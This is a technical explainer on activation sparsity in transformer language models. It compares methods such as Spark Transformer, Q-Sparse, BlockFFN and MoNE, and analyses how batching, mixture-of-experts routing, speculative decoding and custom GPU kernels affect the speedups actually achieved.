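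The approximation was accurate in practice. At the start of training the weights are random, and each gate value is a sum of many random terms, which makes a bell curve likely. The Spark Transformer paper reports that the active share stayed close to 8% until the end of training. It also plots gate values from four layers of the trained model on an essay, and the fitted curves match closely. The paper proves a bound on the error when gate values exactly follow a bell curve, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. With 13,824 neurons and 95% confidence, it allows the active share to be off by 24 percentage points, or about 3,300 neurons, while ordinary sampling variation would be about 30 neurons at most.

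### Quality compared with Gemma 2

Chong You and colleagues trained Spark Transformer on the same 2 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 2B, using the same procedure. Its scores on the benchmarks from the Gemma 2 paper were on average 0.9% lower in relative terms, so a score of 50 would become about 49.6. Two separately trained models can differ by that much by chance, but Spark Transformer's training loss was also slightly higher.

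The sparse model also attends to fewer earlier tokens. It scores all earlier tokens using half the entries of the query and key vectors, then computes full attention for about 256 of them. In the first 80,000 of 500,000 training steps, sparse attention alone gave a slightly lower loss than Gemma 2, and adding the sparse MLP raised the loss again. The small drop in quality therefore seems to come from the MLP.

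Applying statistical top-k to Gemma 2's ordinary gated MLP and attention, without splitting any vectors, gave a clearly higher loss than Gemma 2's, and the gap kept growing. You et al. seem surprised that the split, which was meant to save computation, also improved quality. One possible reason is that it gives the MLP 50% more neurons for the same number of weights. With 8% of neurons active, that means 1,106 active neurons instead of 737.

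Spark Transformer also compares MLP designs in runs one sixth as long as full training. Replacing the activation function with ReLU reduced quality much more than the split MLP did, and squared ReLU saved too little computation. HiRE, an earlier Google method that also used top-k selection, lost 0.8% in quality, but it doubled the training cost and reduced MLP computation by 60%, compared with 72% for the split MLP.

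### How much of the speedup comes from the MLP

You and colleagues report 2.5 times fewer operations per token for the whole model at a context of about 8,000 tokens. Their formulas give the following counts for one layer:

| Part of the layer | Standard | Spark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 127 million | 36 million | 3.5x |
| Comparing and combining earlier tokens | 75 million | 21 million | 3.7x |
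| Attention's weight matrices | 42 million | 42 million | none |
| Total | 245 million | 99 million | 2.5x |

The MLP accounts for about 62% of the operations saved. The sparse MLP alone would reduce operations by a factor of 1.6, and sparse attention alone by a factor of 1.3. These counts assume that every layer attends to all 8,192 tokens. Half of Gemma 2's layers attend to only the most recent 4,096, so the counts somewhat overstate attention's share. At a context of 256 tokens, sparse attention drops no tokens, so the whole saving comes from the MLP.

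The measured speedups are smaller:

| Hardware | Test | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16-core CPU | Decode, various prompt lengths | 1.35–1.79x |
| 4-core CPU | Decode after 4,096 tokens | 1.64x |
| 4-core CPU | Prefill of 4,096 tokens | 1.86x |
| Nvidia T4 GPU | Decode, various prompt lengths | 1.25–1.40x |

All the decode tests were for a single user. On the 16-core CPU, most of the gain came from the MLP when prompts were short and from attention when they were long. The T4 is a modest GPU, and faster ones would probably gain less.

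### Which layers of Gemma 3n use top-k

Google describes Gemma 3n as a "mobile-first architecture" in *Introducing Gemma 3n*. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page lists activation sparsity as a new feature of the model. A later version of the page calls the method statistical top-k and links to the Spark Transformer paper.

The Gemma documentation's configuration for Gemma 3n E4B (*gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B*) sets 95% sparsity for the first 10 of the model's 35 layers and none for the other 25. The configuration for the smaller E2B model (*gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B*) also sets 95% sparsity for the first 10 of its 30 layers.

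| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per MLP | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Active neurons in each of the first 10 layers | about 410 | about 819 |
| Active share across all layers | 68% | 73% |
| MLP weights read, with the gate in full | 79% | 82% |

The last row assumes that the masked layers use the gate-first scheme. The formula in pccx's *Gemma 3N*, a note from a hardware project, is consistent with this. It applies a cutoff to the gate values, equal to their mean plus 1.645 standard deviations (the Gaussian quantile for 95%), and subtracts the cutoff before GELU. It does not split the token's vector. If the note is right, Gemma 3n uses Spark Transformer's selection rule without its gate that takes less computation, and masking can save at most about a fifth of the work in the MLPs.

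The choice of layers is unexpected, since Agarwalla and Lin found that in already trained models, the layers most sensitive to dropped activations were mostly the early ones. Training with the mask may change which layers can tolerate it. Google was willing to release Gemma 3n with very sparse layers, but the model also introduced several other architectural changes, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much capability was lost to the masking.

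### Selecting inputs, blocks or neurons within experts

Other researchers have trained models with different kinds of selection. *Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies top-k to the input of every weight matrix. *BlockFFN* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects blocks of neurons, as a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does, but without a fixed k. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary MoE model and applies top-k to the neurons inside each chosen expert.

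| Method | What it selects | Rule | Gradient for what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark Transformer | Neurons | Gate value above the estimated cutoff | Small, through the cutoff |
| Q-Sparse | Entries in every matrix's input | k largest magnitudes | As if there were no mask |
| BlockFFN | Blocks of neurons | Router value above zero | To the router, from an added training term |
| Mixture of Neuron Experts | Neurons within chosen experts | k largest gate magnitudes | None for that token |

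**Q-Sparse** addresses the gradient problem most directly, using a straight-through estimator. The model applies the mask when it makes a prediction, but training calculates the gradients of the activations as if the mask weren't there. In the eight-neuron example, the dropped neuron still contributes zero to the output, but if a larger value would have helped, its input weights now receive an update in that direction. This keeps idle neurons in training, but the gradient no longer exactly matches the function the model computes.

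Wang and colleagues found that in a 300-million-parameter model with half of the entries masked, ordinary gradients became much smaller in the layers nearest the input. The straight-through estimator kept gradients close to those of a dense model. Removing the estimator or replacing top-k with ReLU raised the training loss considerably. Sparsity also fell during training with ReLU, whereas top-k holds it fixed.

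They trained models with between 300 million and 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss at N parameters and sparsity S:

```
loss = 1.86 + A(S) / N^0.10
A(S) = 0.01 + 1.89 exp(0.05 / (1 − S))
```

At 40% sparsity, A is about 3% higher than for a dense model, which is consistent with their finding that the two performed about equally well. For a fixed number of active parameters, the best sparsity was about 46%, which means training a model with 1.84 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. They also conclude that a large enough sparse model would match a dense one of the same size. The formula implies that the gap shrinks as models grow, but with an exponent of 0.10, halving it would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

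If we extend the formula to 92% sparsity, A would be 77% higher than in a dense model. Spark Transformer masks 92% of its neurons and loses far less. This is probably because Q-Sparse also removes coordinates of the token's vector, which every neuron needs, while Spark Transformer's MLP always uses the whole vector.

Wang and colleagues also provide the fair comparison that was missing from the main relufication studies. They trained Mistral-7B on another 40 billion tokens in five versions, including a dense one:

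| Version | Active parameters | Zeros entering the down projection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7.0 billion | 0% | 64.6 |
| Relufication | 5.0 billion | 79% | 60.8 |
| dReLU | 5.4 billion | 86% | 61.0 |
| Q-Sparse | 2.9 billion | 80% | 61.7 |
| Q-Sparse | 3.8 billion | 60% | 63.7 |

Given the same extra training, both ReLU conversions scored well over three points below the dense model. *Turbo Sparse* trained its dReLU model on almost four times as many tokens, so part of that gap might close with more training. Q-Sparse did better with fewer active parameters, but its sparser version still lost 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues report active parameter counts but not generation speeds.

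In BlockFFN, Song, Zhao and colleagues object that top-k routers give every token the same number of experts and that the selection isn't differentiable. Their router applies ReLU to each expert's score, so the number of active experts can vary, and then rescales the positive scores. Like top-k selection, ReLU gives inactive experts no gradient from the prediction error. ReLU's advantage is that an expert's contribution starts near zero when its score becomes positive, as with Spark Transformer's soft cutoff.

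ReLU alone left about half of the blocks active in the smallest model. Adding two terms to the training loss cut the share to about a fifth, while perplexity rose only from 14.85 to 14.88. One term penalises the probability that any token in a short stretch of text uses a given block. The other encourages neighbouring tokens to use the same blocks. This second term acts on the scores before ReLU, so it can change the score of an inactive block.

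With 1.2 billion parameters and 82% sparsity, BlockFFN had a perplexity of 8.69, compared with 8.87 for a top-k MoE model and 8.49 for a dense model of the same total size. ReMoE, another model with a ReLU router, scored 8.78. BlockFFN typically activated 10% to 15% of its blocks for digits, single letters and programming keywords, and 20% to 25% for English pronouns and Chinese characters.

On a Jetson Orin NX, sparsity made a 2.8-billion-parameter BlockFFN generate text 3.14 times as fast. Song, Zhao and colleagues then added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Speculative decoding alone made generation 1.74 times as fast, and the combination made it 3.67 times as fast. The combined speedup is less than the product of the two because the program must load every block that any of the drafted tokens needs. For translation,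 the combination was slightly slower than sparsity alone.

BlockFFN's blocks load more efficiently than scattered neurons, but every neuron in a selected block takes part in the computation. A researcher therefore can't tell from high block sparsity which individual neurons mattered.

**Mixture of Neuron Experts.** Cheng and colleagues found that, within the selected experts of three existing MoE models, they could drop the 60% of neurons with the smallest gate values with little loss. Many neurons in the selected experts are therefore nearly idle. Their method, MoNE, trains the model to use only the top-ranked neurons in each selected expert. It needs no additional router because each expert's own gate ranks its neurons.

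In a 925-million-parameter model that selects 4 of 64 experts, MoNE averaged 45.65 using half of the active MoE parameters, compared with 45.02 for the ordinary version. MoNE must compute the gate in full, so using half of an expert's weights means keeping a quarter of its neurons: (1 + 2 × 0.25)/3 = 0.5. Choosing neurons at random instead of by rank lowered the average to 42.84.

MoNE's small lead over the ordinary model comes from WNLI, where it answered five more of the 71 questions correctly. On the other nine tasks in the paper's table, the two models average 43.8 and 43.9. The results support equal quality with half the active parameters, but not an improvement.

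Cheng and colleagues used the saved computation to double the number of selected experts. With equal active parameters, MoNE averaged 46.01. A load-balancing term, which penalises an expert for relying on the same neurons for most tokens, raised this to 47.15. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the term raised the average from 51.82 to 53.28, but that gain again came from WNLI. In another test, it lowered the average slightly.

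Balancing may matter more for interpretability than these scores suggest, because spreading activity more evenly would make a model less likely to form "hot" neurons like those in OPT.

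## What happens when a server handles many requests at once

Most of the decoding speedups so far come from tests with a single user. A busy server decodes for many users together, which is called batching, and reuses each weight it loads across their requests. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of batching on a dense Llama-3.1-8B. On an A100, going from one request to 64 raised the output from 59 to 1,285 tokens per second, while each step took only 2.9 times as long. For one user on the same type of GPU, TEAL at 50% sparsity made decoding 1.37 times as fast. Batching helps the server's operator far more than sparsity does, so sparsity has to provide a further saving when requests are already batched.

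### How quickly the union of active neurons grows

A program can skip a neuron's weights only if no token in the batch needs them. What it has to load is the union, meaning every neuron that is active for at least one token. Suppose each neuron is active with probability p, independently for each token. All B tokens in a batch leave it idle with probability (1 − p)^B, so the share of neurons to load is

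```
union = 1 − (1 − p)^B
```

| Batch size | p = 5% | p = 50% | Measured in Llama-3.1-8B at about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 19% | 94% | 92% |
| 8 | 34% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 81% | over 99.9% | not measured |
| 64 | 96% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The measured column comes from Lee and colleagues, who decoded 64 Wikipedia texts with TEAL's cutoffs and counted the weights that at least one text in each group needed, in attention as well as in the MLPs. The results are close to the formula's values. With eight users, a thresholded model reads almost all its weights. A model with 5% of its neurons active keeps its saving with more users, but it too has lost most of it at 32.

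Batching doesn't change how many neurons are active for each token, so someone interpreting one token would still have the same short list of neurons to read. It weakens only the financial reason for keeping that list short.

The union grows more slowly if some neurons are much busier than others. With a separate probability p_i for each neuron, the formula becomes

```
union = average over all neurons of 1 − (1 − p_i)^B
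```

Suppose a tenth of the neurons are active on 32% of tokens and the rest on 2%. The average is still 5%, but a batch of 32 tokens now uses only 53% of the neurons instead of 81%, because different tokens often activate the same neurons.

Different tokens in OPT activate overlapping sets of neurons. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of the neurons in OPT 6.7B were still unused after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text. If every neuron were active on a random 3% of tokens, only about 1% would be unused. They also let the model generate 16 tokens at a time using only down-projection weights it had already loaded, and perplexity rose only slightly. The evidence in *Deja Vu* is weaker. Liu and colleagues observed that the number of active neurons doesn't grow linearly with the batch and took this as a sign of very uneven use, but the same is true of independent neurons. If each is active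 on 5% of tokens, eight tokens need 34% of them, not 40%.

However, those 150 tokens come from one text, and a server's users write about different things. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) batched randomly chosen samples in *Polar Sparsity*. In large batches, the deeper layers of OPT-66B came close to dense, but the early layers stayed sparse because each token activates under 1% of their neurons. The early layers also came close to dense in a simulated batch of 10,000, so most of the neurons that were idle in smaller batches do activate on some inputs.

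Two versions of Llama 2 7B retrained for sparsity lost it faster than OPT as batch size grew. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the short retraining caused this, but the plain ReLU version also started with more neurons active per token, which may be enough to explain its faster loss. If a third of the neurons are active for each token, eight independent tokens together need 96% of them.

A program can also load only part of the union. Liu and colleagues tried this with TEAL by averaging each activation's magnitude over the batch and dropping the entries with the smallest averages. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, they could drop about 60% of the entries entering the down projection for a single token, but only 38% for a batch of four at the same error. Loading the whole union would let them drop only about 13% for that batch if the tokens were independent. As the batch grows, the averages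 depend less on individual tokens, until the method drops the same neurons for every request, as ordinary pruning does.

### When arithmetic becomes the limit

The second problem appears in larger batches. At two bytes per weight, each token adds about one arithmetic operation per byte loaded, so a batch of B tokens performs about B operations per byte. A GPU becomes compute-bound at roughly 100 to 200 operations per byte (*Opportunistic Expert Activation*, 2025), which a dense model reaches at a batch of 100 to 200 tokens. At that batch size, a model with 5% of its neurons active for each token would need over 99% of them for the whole batch, so sparsity would save almost no memory traffic.

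In principle, sparsity could still save arithmetic, because each token needs only 5% of the multiplications. The trouble is that every token needs a different 5%. A program has two ways to handle this:

- It can load the union and multiply every token by all of it. This keeps the multiplication dense, but with 32 tokens and p = 5%, each token is multiplied by 81% of the neurons when it needs 5%.
- It can gather the right neurons separately for each token. This does only the necessary arithmetic, but 32 tokens with 5% each add up to 160% of the weights, more than a dense program reads, unless the GPU's cache catches the repeats.

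The second way also loses the speed of Tensor Cores, the fastest part of the GPU. These units do most of the arithmetic in dense models by multiplying small dense blocks of a fixed size. Kim, Lee and Do (2026) point out in *Unified Static–Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* that Tensor Cores handle sparsity poorly when it differs from token to token, and that their utilisation drops sharply. Their system skips activations only in decode, on the GPU's general-purpose cores, and uses Tensor Cores for prefill.

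Serbin and colleagues accept that skipping whole experts works better than skipping neurons in compute-bound batches, and suggest using their predictors to choose the experts. Lomeli and colleagues say their sparse models are mainly useful for generating one token at a time. Specially written GPU programs can make sparsity useful for larger batches, but they need far sparser activations than thresholding provides.

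### Why mixture-of-experts models lose the saving later

In an MoE model, the router spreads the batch over many experts, so each expert sees a much smaller batch than the server does. With 256 experts and 8 per token, a batch of 128 gives each expert an average of

```
128 × 8 / 256 = 4 tokens
```

If each token activates 6% of the neurons inside an expert, four independent tokens together need 22% of them. A dense MLP with the same active share would process all 128 tokens and need over 99.9% of its neurons. Using experts also raises the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit. In Qwen3, each token uses one in every 16 experts, and *Opportunistic Expert Activation* estimates that the experts become compute-bound only at a batch size of about 1,600.

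The server must also load every expert that any request in the batch selects, and real requests share experts more than chance predicts. In *AgentReplay* (2026), a test of how to benchmark servers, a batch of 32 used about 117 of 256 experts per layer, compared with 163 if the choices had been independent. When the benchmark reproduced only the lengths of the requests and not their tokens, the number fell to 95, so tests with artificial text can exaggerate the overlap. *BASE* (2026) found that decode time in three MoE models rises almost linearly with the number of distinct experts loaded.

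A large enough service loses this advantage too. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the example of 8,192 tokens spread over many GPUs, which works out to 256 tokens per expert. Together, those 256 tokens would use nearly every neuron in the expert. In practice, memory limits the batch size, because the GPUs must also store the keys and values that attention has computed for each user's earlier tokens (the KV cache).

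### Skipping neurons inside experts in vLLM

The most complete test of neuron sparsity on a real server program is by Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*. They modified vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and left the models' weights unchanged. An MoE layer then runs as follows:

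1. The router chooses experts for each token as usual. Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token, and this stays dense.
2. The program computes the gate projection in full for every chosen expert, using vLLM's ordinary dense multiplication.
3. It applies the activation function, drops every neuron whose result is below a cutoff, and lists the others. The cutoff comes from a table that the program builds at start-up for the sparsity the operator wants.
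4. For each token, it gathers the up-projection weights of the listed neurons into a dense block in the GPU's on-chip memory and multiplies. It then does the same with the down projection.
5. If the batch is larger than a limit measured at start-up, the program uses vLLM's original dense code instead.

Computing the full gate limits the speedup of the experts to 3 times, as in any gate-first scheme. The largest speedup for a layer was 2.5 times, for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an RTX 4090. Speedups reached 2.0 times on the H200 and 1.8 times on AMD's MI355X, which has the most memory and computing power of the three GPUs.

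The speedup peaked at batches of 16 to 128. In smaller batches, fixed costs such as launching GPU programs take up much of the time, and in larger ones dense multiplication catches up. Park and colleagues give detailed figures for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the MI355X at a batch of 128:

| Target sparsity | Routed neurons active per token | Up and down weights gathered, relative to dense | Average accuracy | Layer speedup |
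|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 1.00 | 70.9% | 1.00x |
| 60% | 36% | 1.44 | 68.2% | 0.92x |
| 70% | 19% | 0.76 | 67.6% | 1.12x |
| 80% | 11% | 0.44 | 67.7% | 1.42x |
| 85% | 6% | 0.24 | 67.5% | 1.55x |
| 87% | 2% | 0.08 | 65.7% | 1.80x |

The third column is a rough estimate. Step 4 loads weights separately for each token, so if two tokens in one expert need the same neuron, its weights are loaded twice. With four tokens per expert, the total is four times the active share, ignoring any savings from the cache. The sparse code is slower than the dense code at 60% because it gathers more weights than the dense code reads. At 85%, the same would happen at around 17 tokens per expert, or a batch of about 530. The published code stops using the sparse path at 384 tokens.

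The whole model speeds up much less than the layer does. At the 85% setting, Qwen3.5-35B ran up to 1.2 times as fast on the H200 and up to 1.1 times as fast on the MI355X. The routed experts take about 45% of the running time on the H200, so by Amdahl's law, making the layer 1.55 times as fast makes the whole model 1.19 times as fast. If the experts took no time, the whole model would still be only 1.8 times as fast.

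With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the speedup from sparsity on the H200 fell from 1.20 for a single request to 1.13 for 512 requests at once. On the MI355X it fell from 1.09 to 1.00, so sparsity no longer helped.

On the H200, the modified program was 1.11 times as fast for one request with a 1,024-token prompt and a one-token answer, which is hard to explain. Almost all of that work is prefill, which should exceed the 384-token limit and run on the dense path. Unless vLLM split the prompt into small pieces, something other than sparsity produced this gain. If the same thing helped in the other H200 tests, sparsity's contribution there would be closer to the 1.1 times measured on the MI355X.

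### What the sparse experts cost in accuracy

Park and colleagues tested how much sparsity models tolerate by ranking the neurons in each active expert and removing the lowest-ranked, without retraining. They counted a level of sparsity as tolerable if the model kept at least 95% of its average score on five tests of science questions, common sense and truthfulness. Across eight models, the highest tolerable sparsity ranged from 26.5% for Granite 1B, the smallest, to 90.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. It was 84.5% for Qwen3.5-35B and 87.4% for the 122-billion-parameter version.

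Allowing a model to lose 5% of its score is generous, because guessing alone would get 25% or 50% on four of the five tests. At 85% sparsity, Qwen3.5-35B's score falls from 70.9% to 67.5%, and this 3.4-point drop is a larger share of the model's accuracy above guessing than of its total score. Most of the drop, 2.7 points, already occurs at 60% sparsity, which makes the layer slower. Going from 60% to 85% loses only about 0.7 points more, so an operator who accepts the first loss has little reason to choose a sparsity below 85%.

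The five tests also leave out the tasks on which sparsity has done the most damage elsewhere. They all have short answers, and none includes maths problems, programming or long outputs. The method chooses neurons by their gate values, and doing so ruined Llama 3.1 8B's maths scores in Cheon and Kang's tests. Large MoE models may be more robust, but we can't tell from these tests.

Shared experts were much more sensitive to sparsity than routed ones. If the shared expert stays dense, the 122-billion and 397-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 stay within the 5% limit while using less than 2% of the neurons in their chosen routed experts. Reaching 2% by training a model with smaller experts would take about 50 times as many experts. Giving more neurons to the experts that the router ranked highest raised accuracy by at most two points.

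Some of the idle neurons may be useless. In one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B, 284 of the 512 neurons were never active in a test on Wikipedia text at 95% sparsity. A developer could perhaps delete them, though they might respond to kinds of text that the test didn't include. Fewer than ten neurons in the same expert had more than 2,000 activations each, compared with an average of 235. These busiest neurons resemble the "hot" neurons in OPT.

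Training can also make experts sparse. Lomeli and colleagues applied their SiLU-like replacement for ReLU and an L1 penalty to a model that sends each token to two of eight experts. At 88.6% sparsity, the loss rose by about 4%, from 1.981 to 2.064, compared with under 1% in their dense models. Sending each token to one expert instead of two raised the loss slightly more, to 2.073, so skipping neurons inside experts worked slightly better than skipping a whole expert.

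### Polar Sparsity: skipping attention heads instead

In a large batch, the users share the MLP's weights but not their KV caches. Attention has to read a separate cache for each user, so its memory traffic grows with the batch while the traffic from loading the MLP stays the same. Skipping an attention head for one user's token saves memory traffic even if other users' tokens use that head, because each user has a separate cache, whereas an MLP neuron's weights must be loaded if any token in the batch uses them.

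Lee and colleagues calculated the context length above which reading less of the cache saves more bytes than activation sparsity does. They compared TEAL at 50% sparsity with a method that reads only 30% of the cache, both on Llama-3.1-8B. The threshold is roughly 73,000 tokens for a single user, about 3,000 tokens per user with four users, and under 300 per user with eight.

Polar Sparsity therefore moves most of the saving from the MLP to attention. For each layer, Shrestha and colleagues train a small predictor to identify the heads likely to produce the largest outputs for a token, and compute attention only for those heads. They still calculate the new keys and values for every head. Deja Vu didn't calculate them for skipped heads, which could leave gaps in the cache for later tokens that used those heads. The first layer keeps all its heads because it was the most sensitive in every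 model they tested.

OPT-66B kept 30% of its attention heads and also skipped MLP neurons. With contexts of 1,920 tokens, its speedup over the dense model rose from 1.66 times for one request to 2.2 times for a batch of 64. In large batches, it was about twice as fast as with MLP sparsity in the style of Deja Vu. This implies that MLP sparsity alone made the model only around 10% faster at those batch sizes, partly because of the time spent running the predictors. At a batch size of 64, the MLP predictor took four times as long as the attention predictor, and sometimes took more time than it saved.

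Shrestha and colleagues left the MLPs in the Llama models dense because they expected little gain from making them sparse. Llama 2 models ran up to 1.85 times as fast with half of their attention heads active, and Llama 3.1 70B ran 1.51 times as fast with 62.5% active. Llama 3.1 has less to gain because groups of its heads share keys and values, so the program must keep or drop a whole group.

Average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points in these three cases, but it fell more on harder tests. Llama 2 7B dropped from 41.8% to 35.6% on the MMLU exam. The speedups are larger than those from skipping neurons in vLLM, although the models and contexts differ. Their source matters for interpretability, because saving time by skipping attention heads gives developers no reason to make MLP neurons sparse.

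### Drafted tokens are a small batch

Speculative decoding creates a batch even when there is only one user. A small model drafts K tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, along with the position before them. Each pass yields at least one token and at most K + 1. This works well for a dense model, since checking four positions requires the same weights as generating one token. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that an MoE model gains less because the drafted tokens may need different experts.

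With three drafted tokens, the model processes four positions in one pass. If each position independently uses p = 5% of the neurons, the union formula gives 18.5% for the whole pass. If the pass yields three tokens on average, that is 6.2% per token, so drafting would load slightly more MLP weights per token than the 5% loaded in ordinary decoding. It would still save on loading attention weights, because every position uses the same ones.

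Drafted tokens are far from independent, however, because they continue the same text. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured the overlap in Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts for each token:

| How four positions choose their experts | Distinct experts loaded per layer | Experts per token, if three tokens result |
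|---|---|---|
| At random, all experts equally likely | 29.1 | 9.7 |
| At random, but popular experts more often | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| As measured | 19.5 | 6.5 |

At the measured overlap, drafting reduces the number of experts loaded per token from 8 to 6.5. Most of this reduction comes from neighbouring tokens using the same experts, and a little comes from some experts being used more often overall. In this model, a token shares 43% of its experts with the next token. Experts overlap about as much in drafts that the large model rejects as in those it accepts. Across eight models, the average overlap fell from 35% for neighbouring tokens to 26% for tokens three positions apart.

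Checking four positions in an 8-bit version of Qwen3-30B loads almost twice as many bytes as generating one token, but on an H100 it took only 1.22 times as long. Ranjan and colleagues found that the GPU loads expert weights at nearly half of its full bandwidth but attention weights at only about a quarter. The experts make up 67% of the weights a token uses but take 33% of the time. This helps speculative decoding, but it also means that skipping neurons inside experts saves a single user less time than the reduction in bytes loaded would imply.

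Neighbouring tokens also overlap in the individual neurons they activate. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that, for OPT 6.7B with 16 drafted tokens, speculative decoding runs 1.27 times as fast when it skips the neurons that none of the drafted tokens use. If neurons were active at random, the speedup would be 1.20 times. With 64 drafted tokens the speedup was 1.14 times, while random activity would give almost no speedup.

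A developer can increase the overlap through training. BlockFFN, for example, adds a training term that pushes neighbouring tokens towards the same blocks. Song and colleagues found that most of the drafted tokens then use each loaded block, so their program computes every loaded block for all the drafted tokens and discards the results it doesn't need. A developer can also drop small activations while checking the drafts. *Accelerate Speculative Decoding with Sparse Computation in Verification* (2025) does this in attention, MLPs and experts, and reports that the model accepts somewhat fewer drafted tokens in a row.

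If a server handles 32 users with three draft tokens each, every MLP processes 128 positions at once. With p = 5% and independent positions, the union of active neurons rises from 81% without drafts to over 99%. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) describes three stages for MoE models. At first, each extra draft token brings in new experts. Once the batch uses nearly all of them, extra draft tokens add little memory traffic and take little time to check. After that, the GPU becomes compute-bound, and each rejected draft token takes up time that could have gone to another user's request.

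## Training for extreme sparsity and writing GPU kernels to match

Picking different neurons for each token means using slower cores instead of the GPU's Tensor Cores, but it can still be faster than dense computation in a large batch if each token needs very few neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, researchers at Sakana AI and Nvidia trained models that use roughly one neuron in 200 for each token and wrote GPU programs, called kernels, to exploit this sparsity. Their largest model, with 2 billion parameters, processed text 20.5% faster than a dense version and trained 21.9% faster.

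### How an L1 penalty produces zeros

The models have gated MLPs with ReLU in the gate. Training starts from random weights and adds an L1 penalty on the hidden activations:

```
loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of activations in the MLPs, averaged over tokens)
```

The published training code measures the activations at the output of the gate, after ReLU has set negative values to zero. Here λ stays constant from the first step, whereas ProSparse used a similar penalty to convert an already trained model and raised λ in stages.

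The penalty pushes every positive activation down equally hard, whatever its size. Lowering a gate value from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as lowering one from 2.1 to 2.0. A penalty on squared activations would hardly affect small values, so it would leave many small activations instead of zeros.

Suppose that the best gate value for some neuron and token would be a without the penalty, and that using g instead raises the prediction error by c(g − a)²/2. With the penalty, the best value is

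```
g = max(0, a − λ/c)
```

If λ/c is 0.5, gate values of 2.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1.9, 0.2, 0 and 0, so two neurons stay active. For a token with values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, only one neuron stays active. Training can't set each activation separately like this, because every token uses the same neuron weights, but the trade-off is similar. The number of active neurons can therefore vary by token and by layer, without anyone having to choose k.

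Training could lower the L1 penalty without making activations sparser by making the gate's weights ten times smaller and the up projection's ten times larger, which would leave the output unchanged. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, discourages this. The penalty also needs an activation function that outputs exact zeros. When Lomeli and colleagues added an L1 penalty to a model that kept SiLU, they got little sparsity and worse performance.

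### Packing the active neurons while computing the gate

A GPU multiplies large matrices in tiles. The gate's output has a row for each token and a column for each neuron. Each group of threads computes one tile of this output, for example 128 tokens by 256 neurons, in fast on-chip memory before writing it to the GPU's main memory.

ELLPACK (ELL), an established format for sparse matrices, packs each row's nonzero values into a list along with their column numbers. But an entry's place in the list depends on how many nonzero values come before it, and another group of threads may still be computing those earlier values. So a program would normally have to write out the dense result and then read it again to pack it.

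TwELL, short for tile-wise ELLPACK, avoids the second pass by giving each token a separate short list in every tile:

1. A group of threads computes its tile of the gate on the Tensor Cores, as in a dense model.
2. Before writing the tile to main memory, it checks each value. If the value is positive, it increases that token's counter by one and puts the value and the neuron's number in the next free slot.
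3. It writes only the counters and lists to main memory.

Each MLP in these models has 5,632 neurons, or 22 tiles of 256. Each tile's list has 32 four-byte slots, one of which holds the counter. A token's lists therefore take 2.8 kB, compared with 11.3 kB for the dense gate output.

The researchers estimate the chance that a list overflows at around 10⁻³⁴. This seems to assume a token with an average number of active neurons, spread evenly over the tiles. Some tokens activate several hundred neurons. A token with 400 would average 18 per tile, much closer to the limit of 31.

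A second kernel computes the rest of the MLP. It assigns 32 threads to each token, keeps the token's vector on the chip and goes through the lists. For each neuron listed, it computes the up-projection value, multiplies it by the stored gate value, scales the neuron's output vector by the result and adds that to a running total. Fusing the up and down projections in this way avoids writing the activations between them to main memory.

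With 29 active neurons, the average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two projections need about 119,000 multiplications per token instead of 23 million. This 194-fold reduction is enough to make up for the slower cores. But the kernel still fetches weights separately for each token. Over 2,048 tokens, these reads add up to about ten times the size of the two matrices, so the speedup probably depends on the GPU's cache supplying most of them.

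### Why training keeps a dense backup

Training uses the activations twice, once to make the prediction and again to calculate the gradients, so the program has to store them in between. The training kernels merge each token's TwELL lists into one ELL row with room for 128 neurons. All rows have the same width, and making them wide enough for the token with the most active neurons would waste memory on the others. Tokens with more than 128 active neurons therefore go into a dense backup matrix, which the Tensor Cores process as usual. Sakana AI's announcement of *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* says that 99% of tokens take the fast path rather than this backup.

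An ELL row takes 512 bytes, with two bytes for each value and two for each neuron number. The backup has room for an eighth of the tokens in a batch, which adds an average of 1,408 bytes per token. The total of 1.9 kB per token is about a sixth of the dense size, and most of it is reserved for the few tokens that need the backup.

The program computes gradient entries only for active neurons, because ReLU makes the others zero. To update the weights, it also has to rearrange the activations by neuron instead of by token. Neurons active on many tokens then overflow into a dense backup too. If the backup runs out of room, the program drops the excess values and sets a flag so that the training system can enlarge the storage and repeat the step.

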